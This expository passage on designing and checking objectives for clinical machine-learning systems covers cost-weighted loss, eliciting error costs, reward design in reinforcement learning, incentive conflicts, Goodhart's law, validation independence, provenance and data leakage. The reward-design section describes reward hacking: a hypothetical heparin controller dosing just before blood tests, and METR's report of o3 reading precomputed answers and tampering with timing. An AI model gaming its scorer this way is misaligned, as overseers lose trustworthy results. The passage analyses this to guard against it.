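Developers can account for how harmful each type of error is while training the model, or train it without this information and adjust its predictions afterwards. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) advised doing so during training, citing a comparison between dermatologists and a model that classified photographs of skin lesions. Unlike the model, the dermatologists erred on the side of caution by over-diagnosing malignancy, which lowered their apparent accuracy but made them less likely to miss cancers.

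The usual way to follow this advice is to multiply the loss on each case by a weight for its true class. With a weight of 9 on deteriorations and 1 on stable patients, the output that minimises the expected loss for a patient whose real risk is q becomes 9q/(9q + 1 − q) instead of q. For a patient with a 10% risk, this is exactly 0.5. A weighted model that alerts above 0.5 should therefore make the same decisions as an unweighted model that alerts above 0.10, provided the two have learned equally well.

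*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that weighting some errors more heavily than others in a loss function may not work as intended. The paper distinguishes between the loss function's incentives to choose and its incentives to learn. Choosing means turning what the model has learned about a case into an output, and the weights adjust that output as intended. Learning means picking up whatever distinguishes one case from another, which the weights can discourage. Suppose a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alert. The best output is then 0.92 for a patient with a 10% risk and 0.99 for a patient with a 50% risk. These outputs are so close that telling the two patients apart hardly reduces the loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn the difference.

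To test this, Autor and colleagues trained a neural network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or no finding. They gave one disease 99 times the weight of any other class, either during training or by adjusting the predictions of a model trained without weights. They ran each version five times, and the averages are below. Weighted loss is the objective in weighted training, so lower is better. Utility scores the final classifications using the same weights, and higher is better.

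| Disease given extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

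The models trained without weights did better even on the loss that the weighted models were trained to minimise. For pneumonia, the worst of the five unweighted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones on that loss. But the gain in final decisions was modest for pneumonia, smaller for pneumothorax and absent for the other two. The pattern was similar for everyday photographs. When pictures of cats were given extra weight, adjusting afterwards cut the weighted loss by 27% but raised utility only from 0.988 to 0.989.

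Ignoring the costs was worse than either approach. In the pneumonia test, a model trained without weights and left unadjusted had a higher weighted loss than the weighted model. Challen and colleagues were therefore right that costs have to be included at some stage, and the disagreement is about which stage.

These results warrant some caution. They come from one set of X-rays and two standard sets of photographs. For each run, the researchers report results from the point in training that scored best on the test data, which probably overstates how well both methods perform. The problems had many classes, whereas the hospital alert has two, and earlier work by three of the four researchers found only a small effect for a two-class version of the pneumonia task. The results also don't cover distribution shift or systems that make decisions in sequence. Adjusting afterwards works only if the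 model's probabilities are well calibrated or can be recalibrated.

However, a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, cited by Autor and colleagues, concluded that using the costs in making decisions matters more than the stage at which they enter. Training with costs can also be reasonable when a model has to be very simple, such as a points score that a nurse can add up by hand. Such a model cannot get every probability right, so it may be best to make it accurate near the threshold where decisions change. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) pursues this idea by training the model to maximize net benefit directly.

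For the alert, training without costs looks like the better default, mainly because hospital B may have different costs from hospital A. If A's model produces calibrated probabilities, B can adjust for its own costs by changing one threshold. If A's costs are built into the model, B has to undo them or retrain it.

### Getting the costs from people

Few people can say offhand how many times worse a miss is than a false alert. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the largest number of false positives someone would tolerate to find one true positive, and collecting a sensible range instead of a single figure. A surgeon who would accept at most 16 unnecessary operations to find one cancer is choosing a risk threshold of 1/17, or about 6%. Vickers and colleagues describe starting with two risks at which the decision is easy. Nearly everyone would decline a biopsy at a 1% risk of high-grade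 cancer and accept one at 99%. The interviewer then raises the low figure and lowers the high one until the doctor hesitates.

A limit stated in false alerts per true alert is easy to misread because it can describe all alerts together or only those for patients right at the threshold. The CHARTwatch developers sensibly applied their clinicians' limit of two false alerts per true alert to all alerts together. The exchange rate in the threshold formula describes only patients right at the threshold. At hospital A, nine out of ten patients with a predicted risk of 0.10 will be stable, but others who trigger the alert have much higher risks, so the nurses see an average of 3.6 false alerts per true alert. If B's managers heard "no more than four false alarms per real one" and put four into the formula, they would set the threshold at 0.20 and miss patients the nurses wanted to find. A clearer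 question is whether a nurse should visit ten similar patients if only one will deteriorate.

People can also choose between whole sets of results. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) developed this method, called metric elicitation. A nurse might compare A's results with those of a hypothetical version that catches 40 more patients but sets off 600 more false alerts. If the nurse prefers the hypothetical version, that implies they consider a miss at least 15 times as bad as a false alert, and further comparisons narrow the range. The method is attractive because people see consequences instead of ratios, but there is little evidence yet that their answers are reliable. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) tried it with ten people and reported finding no earlier implementation.

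Valuations vary no matter who is asked. Physicians' valuations tend to differ from patients', as Wynants and colleagues note, and those of the nurses who have to respond may differ from both. Official bodies disagree too. In 2013, American heart associations lowered the risk threshold at which they recommended treatment to prevent cardiovascular disease, and a federal task force later chose a higher one.

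So hospital B should check whether its decision would change if the ratio were different. In A's results, the alert catches 400 patients and sends 1,425 false alerts, so it is better than never alerting if a miss is more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alert (1,425/400). Compared with alerting for everyone, it misses 100 patients and avoids 8,075 false alerts, so it is better unless a miss is more than 81 times as bad (8,075/100). If the staff's answers run from 5 to 20, the alert beats both simple policies at every ratio in that range, though the staff would still have to settle on a threshold. An answer of 3 would not rule out the model, because at that ratio the threshold would rise to 0.25 and the system would send fewer alerts.

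### When a hard limit works better

Net benefit gives every false alert the same weight, no matter how many came before it. On a ward, later false alerts often do more harm. The first of a shift takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but by the thirtieth the nurse may stop answering. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes a hospital where an earlier process had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For the new alert, the team had preset goals of 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. It then chose a cut-off meant to avoid alert fatigue and accepted a sensitivity of 76%.

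A limit also makes sense when capacity is fixed. If B has one response team that can make 20 visits a day, a useful measure is how many of the 20 highest-risk patients actually need a visit. Flores and colleagues recommend measures based on a fixed number of cases here, because visiting one patient means not visiting another. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis with different numbers of beds and staff to see how much the best threshold changes.

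Safety requirements often take the form of a minimum sensitivity. *P-WIN deployment* fixed its threshold in advance at the level that had given 80% sensitivity on past data, and also examined thresholds for 90% and 95%. A minimum sensitivity assigns no penalty to false alerts. For the deterioration alert that once had a threshold of 0.72, reaching 90% sensitivity meant about 12 alerts for each true one, before the developers merged repeated alerts about the same episode.

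The two approaches work well together. B could require at least 75% sensitivity and no more than 20 visits a day, then choose the threshold with the highest net benefit among those that meet both requirements. If no threshold meets both, B knows that the model, the staffing or the requirements have to change, which B might have missed by looking only at a single score.

### Rewards for systems that act in sequence

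Some learned systems make a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A self-driving car steers and brakes repeatedly, and a dosing system adjusts a drug every few hours. In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. That total serves as the utility function, and mistakes in it are harder to spot than in a four-cell table.

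In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined reward functions from 19 research papers on self-driving. They could calculate the total reward under nine of these functions for two simple cases: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher total.

They then calculated how high the risk of a crash could be before each function scored driving below staying parked. The arithmetic is the same as for the alert's threshold. Suppose staying parked is worth 0, arriving safely is worth 10 and crashing is worth −100. Driving has the higher expected total as long as the chance of a crash is below 10/(10 + 100), or 9%, so the car should set off even if it will crash on one trip in twelve. To bring the acceptable risk down to one trip in a million, the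 penalty for a crash would have to be about 10 million. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. These functions came from research systems, one of which played a racing game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard. But anyone reviewing a reward function can do the same calculation in minutes.

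Knox and colleagues say a designer can start training with a small penalty for crashing and gradually raise it to its true value if starting with a huge penalty would teach the car never to move. The designer should write down the true value separately, so that a temporary aid to learning does not become the definition of good driving.

These two tests are among the eight checks they propose. Failing any of the first four shows that something is wrong, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

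| Check | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a method instead of a result? | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | A crash halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable level of risk? | Driving is worthwhile even with a crash every few trips |
| Does it have a loophole? | Driving in circles keeps earning a reward for progress |
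| Does it leave out something that matters? | Without a term for comfort, the car accelerates harshly |
| Does it count something twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune it until the system behaved? | The settings may suit only the conditions they tried |
| Is the description complete? | Only one of ten papers examined closely gave all the details |

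Failures were common. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded methods, such as staying near the centre of the lane. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a comprehensive way to validate driving rewards and found only this list. It also notes that driving is too complex for people to realistically check by hand for every behaviour a reward might accidentally encourage. It suggests starting from software that automatically generates critical traffic situations.

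A well-known medical case shows that a sensible reward is not enough to ensure good recommendations. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used intensive-care records to train a system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The reward depended on whether the patient survived, which is what people care about. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the system recommended, but those patients may have been easier to treat, and the records may not contain everything the doctors knew. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether the system had learned optimal treatment. Survival also gives only one signal at the end of a long series of doses, so designers are tempted to reward something they can measure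 sooner, such as blood pressure. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that a system trained that way could reach its blood-pressure targets with harmful doses.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Challen and colleagues described a hypothetical system that controls an infusion of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, and is rewarded based on the results of periodic blood tests. It could learn to give a pulse of the drug just before each test, so that the results look good while control between tests is poor. In 2019 they called such problems only theoretical in medicine.

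Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, now occurs in general-purpose models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described asking OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model's code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. It also interfered with the timing. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, where the model could see how the scoring worked, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks.

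This suggests keeping the scoring code inaccessible to the system and checking results with a measure not used in training. For the heparin system, staff could take some blood samples at times the system cannot predict.

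## Checking whose interests the system serves

A utility function can be precise and free of loopholes and still reflect the wrong people's preferences. Autor and colleagues note that the preferences an engineer builds into a diagnostic system could belong to the doctors who use it, the hospital that buys it or the software company that employs the engineer. The mathematics works equally well for any of them, so somebody has to check for incentive alignment, which means that those who build, sell, run and check a system gain when the people it affects gain.

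### Mapping gains and losses

The check has five steps:

1. List everyone who builds, sells, buys, operates, checks or is subject to the system.
2. Record what each of them gains and loses from each kind of error.
3. Look for a party that profits from an error somebody else bears.
4. Change the objective, the contract or the oversight to remove that profit.
5. Go through the first three steps again, because the change may have created a new conflict.

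For the invented alert, suppose a vendor sells hospital A's model and hospital B is considering a contract. The first two steps might produce this table:

| Party | Role | Effect of a missed patient | Effect of a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Builds and sells | Blame, perhaps a lawsuit or a lost contract | Almost none |
| B's managers | Buy | An investigation, a longer stay, liability | Some paid nursing time |
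| Nurses | Operate | Distress, and an emergency later in the shift | An interruption |
| B's validation team | Checks | Blame for having approved the alert | Complaints from the wards |
| Patients | Are subject to it | Late treatment, possibly death | Lost sleep, and less care while the nurse is elsewhere |

The vendor's row shows the conflict. Misses can harm the vendor but false alerts don't, so it has a reason to send more alerts than the wards want. Suppose the vendor considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alert, while B's managers consider it nine times as bad and ward staff four times. The net benefit of A's 400 true and 1,425 false alerts then depends on whose ratio is used. The last column gives the net benefit of the more sensitive version from the earlier comparison, which sends 40 more true alerts and 600 more false ones.

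| | Ratio | Net benefit, A's alerts | Net benefit, more sensitive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 49 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| B's managers | 9 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Ward staff | 4 | 0.004 | −0.007 |

The vendor, the managers and the ward staff would all rather have A's alerts than none. Compared with A, the more sensitive version is better for the vendor, slightly worse for the managers, and worse than no alerts at all for the ward staff. If the vendor controls the threshold, the wards may get that version after a software update, even if nobody is dishonest.

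A contract that pays the vendor per alert makes the conflict worse, because the vendor profits from false alerts. B could instead pay a fixed fee, keep control of the threshold, and pay less whenever alerts require more than 20 visits a day. That deduction alone would give the vendor a reason to let the model miss patients, which the fifth step should reveal, so B would also require a sensitivity of at least 75%. B should also count the misses itself. Nurses notice every false alert, but finding a miss requires someone to review the records of patients who deteriorated without an alert.

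### Who should set the figure

The vendor has the weakest claim to set the ratio because it bears the least harm. Patients have the most to lose from a miss, but few of them know how a ward copes with fifteen interruptions in a night. Nurses do know, but they have to deal with the false alerts themselves and don't suffer the worst of a miss. It is probably most defensible for B's clinical leaders, who answer for both kinds of harm, to set the ratio after hearing from patients and nurses, and to write down their reasons.

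Replacing this judgment with a formula would still take judgment, because someone has to choose the formula. Averaging the ratios 49, nine and four gives 20.7, which implies a threshold of 4.6%. Averaging the corresponding thresholds of 2%, 10% and 20% gives 10.7%. The hospital would send many more alerts at the first threshold than at the second, although both come from the same three opinions.

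The median avoids this problem, since it gives a ratio of nine and a threshold of 10% either way. It also resists exaggeration, because the vendor could claim a ratio of 499 without changing the median. If everyone prefers thresholds closer to their own, the median beats any other threshold in a majority vote. But it depends on who is consulted. Adding two more nurses who also say four would lower the median ratio to four.

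Voting can fail altogether when the options don't lie along a single line. Suppose B must decide whether the alert should page the nurse, the doctor or both:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Doctor | Both | Nurse |
| Doctors | Nurse | Doctor | Both |
| Managers | Both | Nurse | Doctor |

Two of the three groups prefer paging the doctor to paging both, two prefer paging both to paging the nurse, and two prefer paging the nurse to paging the doctor, so every option loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing each pair without regard to other options, and giving nobody the power to dictate the result.

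Adding up the net benefits doesn't settle the matter either. Each figure is in units of one caught patient as that party values it, so the vendor's 0.037 and the nurses' 0.004 have no common scale. The methods are more useful for finding where a disagreement matters. Here all three parties prefer A's alerts to none, so they can discuss the threshold instead of whether to have alerts.

Consulting people may also change nothing. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) examines documents from four urban AI projects that involved the public. The documents described participation mainly in narrative form and rarely linked a contribution to a specific change in the system. Mushkani proposes a ledger that records who took part, how organisers recruited and paid them, what changed as a result, and a test that engineers can rerun on later versions. Community representatives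 could also have the authority to pause a feature. An entry at B might record that nurses objected to repeated pages at night, that the hospital limited them, and that staff will count night pages after every update. Mushkani has checked that the record format is workable but has not yet tested whether the ledger gives participants more influence.

### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its electronic records software for free. It earned money partly from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that doctors would see while treating patients. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reported in January 2020 that the company had admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid maker in exchange for using the software to influence prescribing. The opioid maker's marketing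 department funded a payment of nearly $1 million and helped design the alert.

The charges in the US Department of Justice's *Information* (2020) describe how Practice Fusion calculated the alert's commercial value. One version of its model predicted 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times what the drug maker paid. The two companies had also discussed screening patients for a history of substance abuse, but they did not pursue an alert for this. An employee preparing the written proposal told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal," and said they would explain it to the client in person.

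Listing who gained and who lost from the alert would have exposed the problem quickly. The drug maker gained from every extra prescription, appropriate or not, and Practice Fusion gained by delivering them, while patients bore the risk of addiction. Doctors saw only what looked like clinical advice. According to the court papers, people chose the alert's criteria, so this was not a case of a model learning the wrong thing. But an ordinary test of whether the alert fired when its criteria were met would have found nothing wrong, and a similar test would miss the same problem in a learned alert with a sponsor's objective.

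The company's admissions cover the opioid scheme. It agreed not to contradict the US Department of Justice's statement of facts if prosecutors later pursued the case. The civil settlement, about $118.6 million of the total, also covered thirteen other alert deals with drug companies, but those claims remain allegations. The criminal settlement required Practice Fusion to get an independent organisation's approval before using any sponsored alert. Prosecutors later alleged that the company had violated the agreement. The two sides settled that dispute too, as the US Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont announced in *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

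### The dispute over nH Predict

The litigation over nH Predict has not yet produced findings of this kind. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, and estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The estates of former patients sued in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage.

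UnitedHealth disputes this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool helps staff plan for patients' discharge, and only physicians deny coverage, without relying on the tool. The company also says that its care coordinators, who can approve care but not deny it, use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. So even by the company's account, a shorter predicted stay could lead to an earlier review, which could end coverage sooner.

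A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let two contract claims proceed, over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to produce documents about the tool's development goals and expected benefits, projected savings on this type of care, how care coordinators were evaluated and paid, and the work of its internal AI review board. The company did not have to hand over the source code or data. The documents about savings and pay may well reveal more than the code about whose interests the system serves.

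The court left open whether the tool determines coverage. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group still denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and the court had not certified the case as a class action. That month the court was still extending deadlines for expert evidence, as the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records.

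News reports often give the tool a "90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces this figure to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned on appeal but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could have been mostly right or mostly wrong, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is not the tool's error rate. But if the figures are correct, an insurer has little financial reason to avoid wrongful denials, since it almost never has to reverse one.

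### When people respond to the system

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. If that is true, comparing the predictions with actual stays would make the tool look extremely accurate even if patients went home too soon, because staff were working to make the two agree. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

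People can also change what goes into a system. A nurse who wants a doctor to come quickly could record a breathing rate of 26 instead of 23, and a nurse tired of alerts could round it down. A loan applicant could borrow a friend's savings for a week to raise their account balance. But an applicant who pays off an overdue debt to improve their credit score may really have become a safer borrower. For each input, developers can ask whether changing it would also change the target. Paying off the debt would make default less likely, but borrowing the savings would not. Keeping the inputs secret makes gaming harder, but it also prevents honest applicants from improving their position or disputing a mistake.

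Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. In their theory, the distribution depends on the model: D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using a model with settings θ. Predictions are performative if D(θ) changes with θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss, ℓ, on the cases Z that its own use produces:

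PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its use produces would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Suppose 30% of a group of patients will deteriorate without extra attention. When a model predicts a risk of p, nurses give the patients enough extra attention to lower the actual rate to 0.30 − 0.5p. A model fitted to old records predicts 30%, and only 15% deteriorate. After retraining, it predicts 15%, so the nurses give less attention and 22.5% deteriorate. The next two versions predict 22.5% and 18.75%, and the predictions eventually settle at 20%, where they match the actual rate.

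The stable model is perfectly calibrated, yet more patients deteriorate under it than under the original (20% compared with 15%). If the loss is the average squared error, the performatively optimal model predicts 27.5%, and 16.25% of patients deteriorate. This prediction is badly calibrated but has a lower loss because rarer outcomes are easier to predict. Here, the lower loss coincides with fewer patients deteriorating than under the stable model, but in a case like the transplant example, a model could reduce its loss by making deaths more certain.

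Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and people respond weakly enough to the predictions. In the example, if each percentage point of predicted risk lowered the actual rate by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, every round of retraining would overshoot by more than the last.

B can't calculate its D(θ) before launch, because it doesn't yet know how the staff will respond. It can at least avoid rewarding anyone for agreeing with the alert, and have a second nurse measure the vital signs of a few randomly chosen patients each week and compare the readings with the charts.

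### Separating builders from checkers

The people who validate a system have incentives too. If B's validation team reports to a manager who has promised to launch the alert by spring, a serious flaw is bad news for the manager, who also decides the team's promotions. A team that helped build the alert may also share the assumptions that most need testing.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office was exceeding its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could plausibly lose in a day. A new model, developed by an employee of the same office, cut the reported figure by about half. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that a spreadsheet in the model had divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look less volatile. The bank had a separate group to review models, but the task force found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under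 pressure from the investment office and may have become more willing to overlook flaws. According to a US Senate subcommittee, the office's trades lost at least $6.2 billion. The faulty model was one of several causes. It was a conventional statistical model, but a machine learning model would have needed the same review.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in 2026, is non-binding. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. JPMorgan's reviewers were formally separate from the traders, but they seem to have lacked the standing to resist them.

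The regulators list misaligned incentives between the reporting lines of developers and validators as a potential conflict of interest. They also state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation's structure. This is reasonable, since a developer's close colleague can review a system more rigorously than a separate department does. But outsiders can check reporting lines much more easily than they can judge rigour, so a hospital without a bank's modelling staff still has good reason to insist on separate lines.

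An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from independence alone.

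An independent validation team takes time to learn how a hospital keeps its records, and it may miss a fault that the builders would have suspected immediately. A small hospital may have no qualified staff to spare for the work. Vendors may also refuse to share their code or training data. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this but still expects banks to validate vendor models and to understand their design, development data and performance.

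B can reduce the cost by dividing the work. The builders can run most of the tests, as long as they hand over all the results, including those from versions they rejected. A separate team then chooses some of the test cases, repeats a sample of the tests and reports to the medical director instead of the project manager. That team needs the authority to delay the launch, and its pay must not depend on whether it approves the alert. If B hires an outside firm, B should choose and pay the firm itself, because a firm that depends on the vendor for work would be in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat.

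## Tracing where the data came from

Hospital B's validation team can rerun tests on the invented alert, but it needs a provenance record of hospital A's data to tell what the results mean. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a record should hold, including the source, the method and date of collection, the rules for including cases, the labels and every processing step. It also calls for a name and a date beside most of these. B also needs to know when each value became available, which values are missing and what A has permission to do with the data.

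Here is a short record for A's data, with every entry invented:

| Item | Hospital A's entry | What B can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Electronic records from A's general wards | Whether B treats similar patients |
| Dates | Admissions from 2022 to 2024 | Whether the model works on admissions later than those it trained on |
| Inclusion rules | All adults, including those receiving end-of-life care | Whether the data match the patients B has in mind |
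| Instruments | Monitors measure pulse and oxygen; nurses count breaths | Whether B's readings mean the same thing |
| Timing | The time the system stored each value, except for diagnosis codes | Whether each input would exist at the moment of prediction |
| Labels | "Yes" if the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care; two doctors reviewed 200 stays and agreed on 190 | How often the labels are wrong |
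| Transformations | Hourly averages; impossible values deleted | Whether B can reproduce the inputs |
| Missing values | No breathing rate for 12% of hours; analysts filled the gaps with the average over all admissions | Whether test data influenced training |
| Rights and consent | Approval to use the records to improve care at A | Whether A may supply the model to B |
| Versions | Version 3, with a hash for each file | Whether the files A tested are the files it described |

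A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one value in the file changes the hash, so B can confirm that nobody has altered the data since A wrote the record.

Even this short record gives B several things to follow up. A's data include patients receiving end-of-life care, whom B's statement of intended use excludes. A's analysts filled in missing breathing rates with an average calculated partly from the test admissions. A's approval covers care at A, so somebody has to find out whether it also covers a model that another hospital will use.

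The doctors' 95% agreement is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose each doctor labelled ten of the 200 stays as deteriorations, but they agreed on only five of those. A colleague who answered "no" every time would have agreed with either of them just as often. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 5% of stays would be expected to agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of them. Kappa divides the doctors' agreement above that level by the maximum possible above it: (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

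### Datasheets, data cards and lineage

In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a list of questions in prose, such as why they made the dataset, who paid for it and what nobody should use it for. A data card gives a similar overview under fixed headings. A buyer can read either in a few minutes, but neither would let B trace an odd breathing rate back to the ward and the processing step that produced it.

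Machine-readable lineage can do that. The usual standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which describes data in terms of entities, activities and agents. A's table of labels and the log of transfers to intensive care would both be entities. The activity would be running the labelling program, which used the log to generate the table, and the agent would be the analyst who ran it. If the log turned out to be faulty, B could follow these links to find everything that depended on it. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) explains that PROV's main purpose is to let different systems exchange such records. It also describes lineage tracking as underused, because it takes work to set up, can slow computation and often brings no immediate benefit.

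Popular tools for logging experiments, such as MLflow, track versions of datasets and models. According to Vonderhaar and colleagues, these tools were not built to record processing steps or the reasons for choosing particular inputs. B would need that information to find A's mistake with the breathing rates.

Records also go missing when people store them apart from the data. In *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026) propose writing the record into each image file. They demonstrated this on an AI-generated picture of two dogs, entering the details by hand. They expect this to be difficult for hundreds of thousands of images.

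Industry and international standards deal more with content and management than with file formats. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a common set of fields for recording a dataset's source, provenance and permitted use. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which began to appear the same year, covers how organisations measure and manage the quality of data for machine learning. A vendor that follows it has a process for finding bad labels, but B still has to check the labels itself. For the alert, a datasheet of two or three pages would probably be enough for the people deciding whether to buy, provided the validation team could get the lineage behind it.

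### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model learns from, or receives as input, information that it would not have in real use, which usually makes its test score too high. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews that had found such errors in scientific papers, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. They were looking for reviews that reported errors, so the totals are a minimum and give no overall rate. But some of the reviews found leakage or related pitfalls in most of the papers they examined, including 156 of 171 papers in law.

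The simplest errors let the test cases influence training. Developers may have no separate test set, leave copies of the same case in both the training and test sets, or fill in missing values before splitting the data, as A's analysts did. Other errors give the model inputs it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan also count tests on the wrong cases as errors, such as tests on patients who already appear in the training data, or on a sample without the borderline cases that are hardest to diagnose.

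Kapoor and Narayanan looked closely at research on predicting civil wars because several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four papers that made this comparison contained leakage. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with a similar problem, and one had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

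A more recent case closely resembles the hospital alert. American hospitals give each stay a set of diagnosis codes, mainly for billing, and finalise them only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict deaths in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. The best model had an AUC of 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other inputs from the same records. The most informative codes included those for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A doctor would learn nothing from a warning based on these, and the codes would not exist yet when the warning was due.

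Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that built prediction models from two versions of this database. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 used the diagnosis codes from that same stay.

Splitting the data properly prevents some kinds of leakage. If every patient had two admissions and A's developers put a random 80% of admissions in the training data, about 80% of the test admissions would belong to patients who were also in the training data. A split by patient avoids this by keeping all of a person's admissions in the same set. A split by time trains the model on earlier admissions and tests it on later ones, and a split by site reserves a whole ward or hospital for testing. Splitting by patient may slightly understate how well the alert would work at A, where some patients will return, but almost none of B's patients will be in the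 training data.

None of these splits would have exposed the problem with the diagnosis codes. Ramadan and colleagues split their data by date and kept patients separate, and the AUC was still 0.976. To catch this kind of leak, B's team can pick some past moments at random, reconstruct what the record system had stored by then, and compare that with the inputs in A's data. Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on storage times because other timestamps can be misleading. For example, some codes are flagged "present on admission", but staff add the flag after assigning the code.

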